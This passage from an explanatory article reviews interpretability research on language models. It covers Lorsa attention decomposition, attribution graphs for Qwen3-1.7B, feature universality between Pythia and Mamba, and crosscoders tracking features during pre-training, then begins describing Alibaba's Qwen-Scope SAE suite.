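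MLP blocks can't be split exactly into contributions from each feature, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. The approximation used by He and colleagues works for functions of the form x · σ(x), where σ acts as a gate. They hold the gate at the value it had on the actual input and treat everything else as linear. With a ReLU, the gate is either 0 or 1. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1. The total is 2, so the gate is open and the features' contributions are 3 and −1. If the second feature subtracts 4 instead, the total is −1 and the gate closes. Both contributions are then zero, even though the second feature switched the neuron off. The approximation is therefore much better at explaining why something is active than why something isn't.

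The study's most important finding for the team's later work was that several attention heads can build one feature together. OpenMOSS describes this as "an example of Attention Superposition in the wild" in the release notes for its code library, now called *Llamascopium*. A researcher who studies one head at a time may therefore see only fragments of a computation.

### Making the MLP part linear

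Three months later the team removed the MLP approximation. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The strength of an active transcoder feature is a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, and the feature adds a fixed direction, multiplied by that strength, to the residual stream. If the set of active features and the attention weights are held fixed, every step from the input to the output is then linear.

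In a linear graph, one can trace contributions to the output back through any number of steps by multiplying. Suppose feature C has strength 4 and adds 2 to the output token's score, or 0.5 per unit of strength. If 3 of C's 4 units come from feature A and 1 from feature B, then A contributes 1.5 to the score through C, and B contributes 0.5. The same rule divides A's 1.5 among the features that activated A, and so on down to the input tokens. A single backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, gives these totals for all features at once, whereas patching would need a separate run for each feature.

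A graph can also start from a feature in the middle of the model and explain what activated it. Ge and colleagues call the result a local circuit, as opposed to an end-to-end circuit that explains the output. They apply the method at scale with a technique called Hierarchical Attribution, and used the pipeline to study three behaviours:

- matching brackets
- induction
- indirect object identification, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"

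All three were already standard test cases for circuit research, so they are a good check on a new method but weak evidence of what it can find in unfamiliar cases. OpenMOSS describes the technique as promising for "industrial sized language models", but in 2024 this was more a hope than a result, since GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters.

The graph is exactly linear for the modified model, in which SAEs and transcoders replace the original activations. Whether the original model works the same way depends on how good these substitutes are. The linearity also covers only the OV circuits and the MLP blocks. Ge and colleagues' graph could show that "Mary" at the start of the sentence contributed to the output through some head, but it treated the head's attention to "Mary" rather than "John" as a fixed number.

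### What Lorsa changes in an attention layer

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a substitute for the attention layer. It starts from the hypothesis of attention superposition, under which a single head performs several unrelated functions and a single function may be spread over several heads. The paper calls each such function an attention unit.

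The evidence that a single head does several jobs is fairly strong. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also produce acronyms and copy tokens. Another group tried to interpret all the heads in GPT-2 and failed for more than 90% of them, although a head can be hard to interpret for other reasons too. As evidence that some units are spread over several heads, He and colleagues cite the Othello result, a similar finding by another team, and their own estimate that this is true of about 25% of the units they learned. If that estimate is right, most units sit mainly in one head, and the more common difficulty is that each head contains many of them.

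Anthropic had been working on the same problem. Its researchers built a toy model in which two heads carried five attention units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call attention superposition one of their team's priorities, but they ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

The Fudan team's substitute is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It takes the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output, much as a transcoder does for an MLP block. A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads, and each can read only one direction from the tokens it attends to and write only one direction to the current token. Head h computes

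z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

where w_v is the direction it reads and z_i is a single number, its activation at token i. The layer keeps the K heads with the largest activations at each token, sets the rest to zero, and outputs the sum of z_i × w_o over the heads it kept, where w_o is each head's writing direction. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the real layer's output. As in a Top-k SAE, there is no sparsity penalty.

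For Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of layer compare as follows:

| | Llama's attention layer | Lorsa layer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 32 | 256 |
| Numbers each head carries between tokens | 128 | 1 |
| Heads active per token | 32 | 128 |
| Weights | 64 million | 512 million |

An ordinary layer thus carries 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers to each token, and the Lorsa layer carries 128. A person can inspect 128 labelled contributions, or at least the largest dozen. But the Lorsa layers for all 32 layers of Llama have over 16 billion weights in total, about twice as many as Llama itself. He and colleagues trained them on 800 million tokens from SlimPajama and trained a smaller set for Pythia-160M, an open research model.

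The shared QK circuits in the table are a compromise. Ideally each of the 32,000 heads would have its own simple QK circuit. But performance dropped significantly when the team made the QK circuits smaller than those of the original model, which may mean that determining where to attend takes several dimensions even for a single unit. The team therefore kept the circuits at full size and let 128 heads share each one to save weights. He and colleagues concede that a group of heads with shared QK weights is almost identical to one ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on what it carries. They treat the group's members as separate heads because they often have related but distinct functions, though some groups have no clear common theme.

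An SAE on the attention output, such as those in Llama Scope, also describes what the layer wrote in terms of single directions. An SAE feature's activation can be split among heads and earlier tokens, but if five heads contributed, explaining where the information came from involves five attention patterns, each of which also reflects whatever else that head was doing. A Lorsa head has exactly one attention pattern, and the products A_ij (w_v · x_j) show how much of the head's activation came from each earlier token. The team calls this list of products the head's z pattern.

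### What the Lorsa heads do

One head that He and colleagues describe in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". If a text contains "thank you" and later "thank" again, the head attends from the second "thank" to the earlier "you", because the query matches "the current token is *thank*" with "the previous token is *thank* and the current token is *you*". Its reading direction mainly picks up features for "you" and "your". To use invented numbers, if the attention weight is 0.9 and the reading is 4, the head's activation is 3.6, and it writes 3.6 times a direction that makes "you" more likely as the next token. In the original model, two heads of layer 5 share this function almost equally, and both also perform induction in general.

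The researchers searched for other known functions by path patching. They removed one Lorsa head's output and let the effect travel only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks, not through other attention heads. This is a form of the patching that the Othello study set out to avoid, but it is useful here as a separate check, because it measures what happens when a head is missing instead of trusting the attribution formula. They found these types in Pythia-160M:

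- **Induction heads**, including separate ones for last names, for abbreviations and for Italian text.
- **Name mover heads**, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence.
- **Successor heads**, one of which attends to the previous number and predicts the next.
- **Copy suppression heads**, one of which attends to an earlier subject and makes the model less likely to repeat it.
- **Attention sinks**, which attend to the first token of the text whatever it contains.

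Other heads have narrower roles, such as one for Apple and its products and one for years of birth and death.

He and colleagues describe these as cleaner and finer-grained versions of the original heads. They are probably finer-grained partly because of Lorsa's design. An ordinary induction head carries 128 numbers, enough to copy almost any token with one general rule. A Lorsa head writes a single direction, so it can't represent "copy whatever came next last time" even if that is what the model does. Lorsa has to split the rule into thousands of special cases, such as one head for "you" and another for surnames. The existence of a "you" head is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for "you". In some cases, the group of heads with shared QK weights may be the more natural unit.

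The arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B are more surprising. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the last token. One is active when the number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. The first condition leaves 17 candidates, the second cuts them to 34, 35 and 36, and the third leaves only 36. Three more heads do the same for 62. None of the six identifies a number alone, and this pattern would be hard to spot in Llama's ordinary heads. The team also found heads in Llama that attend over long distances to tokens on a particular topic.

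To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had a language model describe Lorsa heads and SAE features of the same dictionary size in Pythia-160M and scored how well it did. Across 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, with 100 heads or features in each group, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 comparisons, so some of the differences are probably real. But a 6 to 3 split would not be unusual if neither method were better overall. They call the result "parity", which seems right for a 160-million-parameter model. The scores don't cover Llama, and both methods did worse in deeper layers. That is a bad sign for larger models if the features themselves are the cause, but the labelling model may instead be struggling with long-range dependencies.

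The conference version of the paper adds two results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report "subtoken induction heads", which match and continue patterns of characters within tokens rather than patterns of whole tokens. They also replaced every part of a toy transformer with sparse components, and say this revealed clean circuits through the whole model. The toy experiment was an early version of the team's next project, which used a real language model.

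### Low-rank attention outputs

Between Lorsa and that next step, the team worked on the dead features that had spoiled Llama Scope's wide attention SAEs. In August 2025, it proposed that the low effective rank of attention outputs causes these dead features. This low rank matters for any method that learns a dictionary of writing directions for attention, including Lorsa.

A three-dimensional example shows why Active Subspace Initialization, the remedy from Wang and colleagues, helps. Suppose all activations lie close to the plane of the first two coordinates. On the activation (1, 0, 0), a feature that starts with the direction (0.1, 0, 0.99) scores only 0.1, while another at (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.8. A Top-k SAE keeps selecting other features over the first, which stays dead. The method removes the useless third coordinate before training starts. Rescaled to unit length, the first feature's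 direction becomes (1, 0, 0), which scores 1, so the SAE selects it.

The user has to choose how many dimensions count as "active". If the number is too small, no feature starts near the weaker directions the model also uses, and at 4,096 the method is the same as ordinary random initialization. Wang and colleagues therefore measured dead features, reconstruction error and Delta LM loss over a range of choices.

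The method nearly eliminated dead features at ordinary dictionary sizes, but it solves a different problem from Lorsa's. Better initialization gives an attention SAE more usable features. Each feature may still combine contributions from several heads, and its activation strength still doesn't explain why those heads attended where they did.

### From Anthropic's circuit tracing to complete replacement models

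Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) made attribution graphs the standard way to present this kind of analysis. Anthropic replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. When a model carries the same concept through many layers, one feature can replace a chain of near-copies, which shortens the graph.

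Anthropic then builds a local replacement model for a particular prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says that this model uses the attention patterns from the original run and fixes the normalisation denominators, because both would otherwise make the graph nonlinear. The researchers add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it doesn't show that the features explain the output. That depends on how much of the computation passes through features and how much through error nodes.

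Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows that information moved from one token to another but not why. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation. In May 2025 the company released its tools (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025) with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, so other groups could generate graphs for open models and build on the method.

OpenMOSS introduced its extension on 12 February 2026 in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. A complete replacement model combines transcoders for the MLP blocks with Lorsa for the attention layers, so both main kinds of block are sparse and a graph can contain attention nodes with their own labels. The method builds directly on the team's earlier papers. It traces contributions backwards through a linear graph, as in the GPT-2 study, and splits attention scores into pairs of features, as in the Othello-GPT study, with Lorsa heads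 that are simple enough to make this split meaningful. Anthropic has also extended its attribution graphs to attention.

The public release is called Llama Scope 2, but it covers Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a fifth the size of the Llama model in the first suite. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. The layer 15 Lorsa, listed on Neuronpedia as *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, has about 16,000 heads. On each token, 64 of them are active, or around 0.4%, the same share as in the Lorsa layers for Llama.

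### Reading a graph on Qwen3-1.7B

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) illustrates the release with a graph for a well-known test prompt, which asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph shows transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. Lin and colleagues don't discuss its individual nodes, so the following walk-through uses invented labels and numbers to show how the pieces fit together.

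1. At the token "Dallas", a circle detects the city and writes "Texas" into the residual stream there.
2. At the last token of the prompt, a triangle reads "Texas" from the "Dallas" position and writes it into the last position. Its z pattern shows that 95% of its activation came from "Dallas".
3. A second circle at the last token is active because both "Texas" and "capital city" are present. It raises the score of "Austin".

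In Anthropic's original version, an arrow would run directly from the "Texas" feature at "Dallas" to the circle in step 3. The triangle shows the transfer as a separate, labeled step, and a researcher can open its dashboard to see which other texts activate it. If it carries US states in general, that finding is more useful than an arrow that applies to one prompt.

The new graphs can also explain why the triangle attended to "Dallas". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists, for each Lorsa node, the features that contributed most to its attention, both singly and in pairs. Suppose two features are active at the last token and two at "Dallas", and the score of 3 splits like this:

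| | "US place" at "Dallas" | "start of a name" at "Dallas" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a location is needed" at the last token | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| "end of a question" at the last token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

The pairwise view shows that the head mainly connects a need for a location with a US place. The totals, or marginal view, give each feature's overall effect. They are easier to read but can be misleading. "Start of a name" has a total of only −0.5 here because it helps with one partner and hurts with the other. But the pairwise list gets long quickly, since 50 active features at each of two tokens make 2,500 pairs.

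A graph like this is a hypothesis about the model that an intervention can test. If the triangle carries the state, replacing its "Texas" input with "California" should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

### How far to trust the new graphs

The release announcement and Neuronpedia's page give no fidelity or error figures for the Qwen3-1.7B replacement model. Anthropic reports two scores for its own graphs. The replacement score measures roughly how much of the influence on the output travels from the input through features instead of error nodes. If features carry 7 of every 10 units of influence and error nodes carry 3, the score is 70%. The completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Published scores for Qwen3-1.7B, with and without Lorsa, would show how much accuracy the replacement model loses by also explaining attention.

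Replacing attention as well as the MLP blocks probably makes the replacement model less accurate, because every substitute makes errors and a complete replacement model has about twice as many substitutes as one that leaves attention alone. If each substitute in a 30-layer model preserved 98% of the signal and the losses simply multiplied, replacing only the MLP blocks would preserve about 55%, and replacing the attention layers as well would preserve about 30%. Real errors may not accumulate this way, and error nodes can restore the exact output on a given prompt, but the explanation then depends more on parts that nobody has interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes this problem in an earlier SAE-based circuit method, where removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

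A more basic worry is that Lorsa's attention patterns may differ from the original model's. Anthropic's original method doesn't explain attention patterns, but it uses the model's own, whereas Lorsa learns new ones and is trained only to match the layer's output. If "Texas" appears twice in a text, the original head may read it from the first occurrence and the Lorsa head from the second, with almost the same result. QK tracing would then correctly explain Lorsa's attention but not the original model's. In the 2025 paper, He and colleagues report that Lorsa's QK circuits are not just copies of the original ones. They present this as a sign that Lorsa learns something new, which may be true, but it also means that agreement with the original model needs checking for each prompt. One way to check is to block attention in the original model between two tokens that the graph links, and see whether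 the output changes as the graph predicts.

Other researchers avoid replacement models altogether. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces ACC++, which looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another. It needs one run of the original model, without a replacement model or patching, so its results can't reflect a substitute's routing instead of the original model's. But its signals don't come from a shared dictionary with labels and examples, as Lorsa's heads and transcoder features do. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead trains the original model further to make its attention sparse. This removes the gap between the model and its explanation, but the model being studied is no longer the one people were using.

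## What Fudan found by comparing architectures and training stages

A feature or circuit found in one model is much more useful if other models contain it too. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share features and circuits by comparing a Transformer with a model of a different design. A second Fudan study followed individual models' features through training. Both papers passed peer review at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They use sparse dictionaries to answer scientific questions instead of proposing a new tool.

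### Matching features between a Transformer and Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. It has no attention heads, so it can use only the information about earlier tokens that remains in that state.

The researchers compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a Transformer. The two models have the same training data, tokenizer and activation vector size (768 numbers), so architecture is the main difference between them. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba.

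Wang and colleagues ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each token. They compared these strengths because the two models' activation spaces have unrelated axes, which would make comparing feature directions meaningless. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature, at any layer, whose strengths had the highest Pearson correlation with the Pythia feature's strengths. A correlation of 1 means the two features' strengths rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

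The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681. That number means little by itself, because the best of almost 590,000 candidates will look fairly good by luck. The team therefore measured several reference points:

- **Random dictionaries** of the same size and sparsity have less than a 1% chance of averaging above 0.196.
- **Single neurons** in the two models average 0.291.
- **Two Pythia models** trained from different random seeds average 0.725.
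- **Two sets of SAEs** trained on the same Pythia model average 0.806.

Even two SAEs trained on identical activations fall 0.194 short of a perfect match. Retraining the model adds 0.081 to that gap, and switching to Mamba adds only another 0.044. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba therefore seems to come from randomness in training the SAEs rather than from the difference in architecture.

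There is no natural cutoff for calling two features the same, so the share that matched depends on the cutoff chosen. More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. For over 60%, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia model. Matched features also tend to be at the same relative depth, with layer 5 of Pythia's 12 corresponding to roughly layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

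The result held up when the team changed the set-up:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as wide | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Computer code as test text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The first two columns differ by 0.03 to 0.06 in every row. The last row also makes it much less likely that the finding applies only to tiny models, although 2.8 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

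I would put less weight on the exact size of the gap.

Mamba has twice as many SAEs, so each Pythia feature had twice as many chances of a good match there. The averages also depend on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features gives 0.74, higher than the 0.71 for the reverse search between the two Pythia models, even though Pythia is presumably not more like Mamba than like another Pythia. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to simple features, which are easy to match and appear in more of Mamba's layers.

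The results for RWKV, a hybrid of a recurrent network and a Transformer, are weaker. Its features' best matches in Pythia average only 0.49. The paper describes this as consistent with its other results, but without a second RWKV model for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or poorer SAEs caused the drop.

### Why a low correlation is hard to interpret

Simple features match best across architectures. A Pythia feature for the phrase "more or less" has a correlation of 0.83 with its Mamba counterpart, while a broader feature for kinds of intellectual works has a correlation of only 0.355 with a Mamba feature for words about books, videos and events.

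This is partly because correlation depends on how strongly features fire as well as where. Suppose two features fire on the same two tokens out of 1,000, one with strengths 3 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 3. Their locations match exactly, but their correlation is only about 0.6. Features for broad concepts have more room to differ in strength than features for single words.

A low score can therefore mean that Mamba lacks the concept, or that it has the concept but weights the examples differently. Most features scoring below about 0.2 were also uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues say they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. The method is thus much better at finding similarities than differences, and the SAEs may have missed rare features on which the models differ.

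The evidence on complexity is shaky because it relies on GPT-4o's ratings, which explained 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 features. GPT-4o's ratings of whether a feature has a single meaning explained 17% of the variation in experts' ratings of 32 features.

Lan, Torr and colleagues asked similar questions in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, which used SAEs to compare how different language models represent concepts. They first posted their paper in October 2024, the same month the Fudan team posted theirs.

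### Induction in Mamba and the Off-by-One motif

Two features that fire together might still feed different computations, so the Fudan team also compared the circuit for induction, the continuation of repeated phrases such as "Harry Potter". In a Transformer, the induction head relies on an earlier head that copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter".

In each Mamba layer, a short convolution before the state mixes a token's vector with those of the three previous tokens. To find out which parts matter, the researchers used path patching on random sequences of the form A B … A. They patched in values from runs with A or B altered and measured how far the output score of B fell.

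1. Patching the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had little.
2. Patching layer 17's input to the state had a large effect only at the token after B, where it lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. At B itself it did almost nothing.
3. The convolution at that later token combines A and B. Altering what it received from either one lowered the score by 8 to 15 points.

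Wang and colleagues found that Mamba writes a token's information into its state one position after the token, which they call the Off-by-One motif. In a text that begins "Harry Potter said", for example, Mamba stores the pair "Harry" and "Potter" while reading "said". The delay isn't necessary, because the convolution at "Potter" can already draw on "Harry". The team found the same delay for names in indirect object identification but could not explain it.

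The finding has fairly good independent support. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had reported it three months earlier in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024). In the 370-million-parameter Mamba they studied, the convolution in layer 39 shifts names one position forward. They couldn't explain it either. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) then examined Mamba models trained on artificial lists of keys and values. In models that could do the task, the first layer's convolution usually moved both the key and its value to the position right after the value, where the next key is.

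*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes mathematically how such pairs can share one state. In its minimal circuit, the state after token t is a sum over the tokens so far:

h_t = Σ_τ x̂_τ B_τᵀ

Here x̂_τ is the stored content and B_τ is its key. Multiplying the state by a query C_t gives Σ_τ x̂_τ (B_τ · C_t), which weights each stored item by how well its key matches the query. This is close to attention without the softmax. But the formula works at whichever position the model stores the pair, so it doesn't explain the delay.

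Fudan's claim that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm is reasonable at this level of description. But it is based on one small Mamba model and a comparison by eye, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not quantify the circuits' similarity.

### Dating features during training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied when features form. They trained crosscoders, which share one dictionary of features across several versions of a model, on snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 published snapshots of each model, from step 0 to the final step, 143,000, and concentrated on one middle layer in each model. Their largest crosscoder for the small model has 98,304 features and about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, thirty times as many weights as the model itself.

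Each feature has a decoder direction for every snapshot, and the length of that direction, called the decoder norm, shows roughly when the feature formed. If a snapshot lacks the feature's concept, a long direction would worsen that snapshot's reconstruction and increase the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks the direction towards zero.

The team checked this by training linear probes to predict from each snapshot's activations whether a feature was active. Probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867, so features with larger decoder norms tended to be easier to predict.

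Most features follow one of two patterns. Initialization features are present in the untrained network, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Emergent features start forming around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peak at very different times. Feature directions also change sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They rotate much more slowly after that, and most emergent features persist once formed.

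Simple features tend to form first. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features tied to a particular kind of context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense for induction, which depends on information about preceding tokens.

The general relationship between complexity and timing is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random emergent features, and its ratings correlated at 0.309 with the step at which each feature peaked. Complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing. Peak times are also imprecise late in training, where the chosen snapshots are almost 14,000 steps apart.

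One concept can also appear as several features. Wang and colleagues had warned that crosscoders might represent a shared concept as two different ones if its activation pattern varied, and Ge and colleagues found a version of this problem. Three features in their largest crosscoder respond to long repeated passages, but each exists during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. A feature that seems new can therefore reflect a change in an existing concept. Ge and colleagues say this is rare and mostly affects features that fire often.

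No one appears to have independently repeated the timing results. *Crosscoding Through Time* comes closest, reporting results for crosscoders trained on pairs and triplets of snapshots with three random seeds. Most of the crosscoders' reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2, but when the snapshots were far apart in training, more features died and the loss rose by about 0.35. This supports the general method but suggests that matching features across long stretches of training is harder.

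### The two-phase account

The model's loss falls quickly before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model starts in a statistical learning phase, in which it mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens follow which. For example, it might learn that "Kong" usually follows "Hong" without representing what the text is about. The model then enters a feature learning phase, in which it reduces its loss further by forming sparse features in superposition.

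The researchers compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens. Early in training, the predictions rapidly moved closer to both, while the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only those frequencies.

They also measured how much space the features occupy. The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d_i is its decoder direction and d̂_i is the same direction at length one. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. Three equally long directions 120 degrees apart in a plane score 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each, so their total is 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. If two features point the same way, they score only ½ each. In both Pythia models the total first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the small model. The researchers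 infer that the initialization features get compressed to make room for new ones.

The level of this measure depends on the dictionary. Ge and colleagues suggest that the larger model scored lower because its crosscoder had too few features. The shape of the curve is better evidence, since it was the same in both models.

A dictionary shared by 32 snapshots could also miss features that exist only briefly, making the early phase seem to have fewer features than it did. However, the crosscoders reconstructed each snapshot about as well as SAEs trained on that snapshot alone, which is evidence against this concern. The account also fits the middle layers better than the earliest ones, because most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M exist from initialization.

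*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) divides pre-training into three phases instead of two. It measures the overall geometry of activations in Pythia and OLMo models, including effective rank, so its phases don't depend on a learned dictionary. The two accounts may be compatible, because a change in overall geometry need not coincide with the formation of features. But the difference is a reason to treat "two phases" as a rough description.

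### Linking features to task performance

The team then tested whether the features affect what the model can do. One task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The teachers near the desk are". For each feature, they measured how much stronger it was in this sentence than in one with "teacher", then multiplied that difference by the feature's estimated effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is". If a plural feature has strength 3 in the first sentence and 0 in the second, and each unit adds 0.4 to the preference, its contribution is 1.2. The effect per unit isn't constant, so the team averaged it over ten points between the two sentences.

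Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or detect where they end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times, which suggests that the model's solution kept changing. Some of these shifts could also come from the crosscoder splitting one concept across features over time.

To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-ranked features, and separately removed everything except them. They report that a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance across tasks and snapshots. Indirect object identification was an exception, according to their appendix. Removing the top features seriously damaged performance on that task, but keeping only those features did not restore it. The crosscoder covers a single layer, and this task probably needs many features working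 together.

Ge and colleagues describe the results as causal connections between feature evolution and performance. The ablations are good evidence that a given snapshot uses these features, but they don't show that performance improved because the features formed. Testing that would require intervening during training, for example by suppressing the plural features as they emerge and checking whether the model still learns agreement at the usual point in training.

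## How Alibaba uses sparse autoencoders to develop Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen team wants to use sparse dictionaries to build better models, while Fudan's researchers use them mostly to find out how a model works. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope project applies SAE features to work that any model developer has to do: correcting bad outputs, fine-tuning, filtering and writing training data, and choosing benchmarks. These uses are easier to judge than circuit research because each has a measurable result and can usually be compared with an existing method that needs fewer resources. The Qwen team made this comparison in only some cases.

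### What Alibaba released

According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, the SAE suite came out in April 2026. The *Qwen-Scope* report followed in May. The suite contains 544 SAEs for seven models, divided into 14 groups. Each group covers every layer of one model at one setting.

| Model | Type | Layers | Features per SAE | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 28 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
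| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 36 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 24 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 64 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 48 | 32K / 128K | 50 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 40 | 32K / 128K | 50 / 100 |

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits its MLP blocks into many "experts" and uses only a few per token, so Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. For the two models of this type, the wider SAEs also have twice as many active features, so comparing the two groups can't show which change made a difference. Six of the seven models are base models, and the 27B model is the chat version.

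Because the SAEs cover only the residual stream, they can't show whether a feature came from the attention block or the MLP block. That would be a serious gap for circuit tracing, but it matters less for Alibaba's intended uses.

Alibaba Cloud says it trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the Qwen models' own pretraining text. The team added OpenAI's extra loss term for dead features and reports that almost all the SAEs ended up with a negligible number of dead features. It also discarded activation vectors of extreme length, which came mostly from the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so readings at that token are suspect in those two models. *Qwen-Scope* gives no reconstruction error or Delta LM loss for any of the SAEs, so anyone comparing them with Llama Scope or Gemma Scope will have to measure these first.

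Outsiders can't retrain the suite because the pretraining text is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* provides a partial substitute, a set of SAEs trained on the public FineWeb-Edu dataset for the chat versions of several Qwen3 models. These SAEs also cover attention and MLP outputs.

The weights are free to download, but the terms are stricter than Llama Scope's Apache 2.0 licence. The *Qwen-Scope* model card for the 30B model lists Alibaba's "qwen" licence. It also prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", or to produce harmful content that violates public order or "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorisation automatically. The first prohibition is hard to interpret because most of the applications Alibaba advertises change what a model does, and a company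 steering its own product isn't obviously doing scientific research.

### How the team finds a language's features

Qwen-Scope grew out of research on multilingual models. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that activate for only one language. Boyi Deng, from the University of Science and Technology of China, later interned at Alibaba and became a core contributor to the project, which his co-author Yu Wan leads.

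They gave each feature a score for each language:

ν = μ − γ

Here μ is the feature's average strength on text in that language, and γ is its average across the other languages. A feature that averages 8.0 on Chinese and 0.3 on the rest scores 7.7 for Chinese. The researchers calculated the scores on 100 sentences translated into ten languages, so that only the language changed. For most languages, one feature scored far above all the others.

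The study used Gemma Scope for two Gemma models and Fudan's Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, so part of the evidence for Alibaba's later work came from Fudan's suite. When Deng and colleagues removed the top two features for a language from the residual stream, the model's prediction loss rose much more in that language than in others. The features also respond to context, since starting a sentence in Spanish strengthened the Spanish feature on a French or Korean noun at the end.

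The features don't separate languages perfectly. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and removing it hurt the model's performance in both languages.

The researchers then used these features to control which language a model writes in. The simplest method uses a difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation on text in one language minus the average on text in another. Adding this direction while the model runs pushes it towards the first language. Deng and colleagues kept this direction and used the SAE feature to determine when to apply it, and they report better control than with the direction alone. This is one of the few direct comparisons in Alibaba's SAE work between an SAE-based method and a simpler one.

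### Stopping unwanted switches into Chinese

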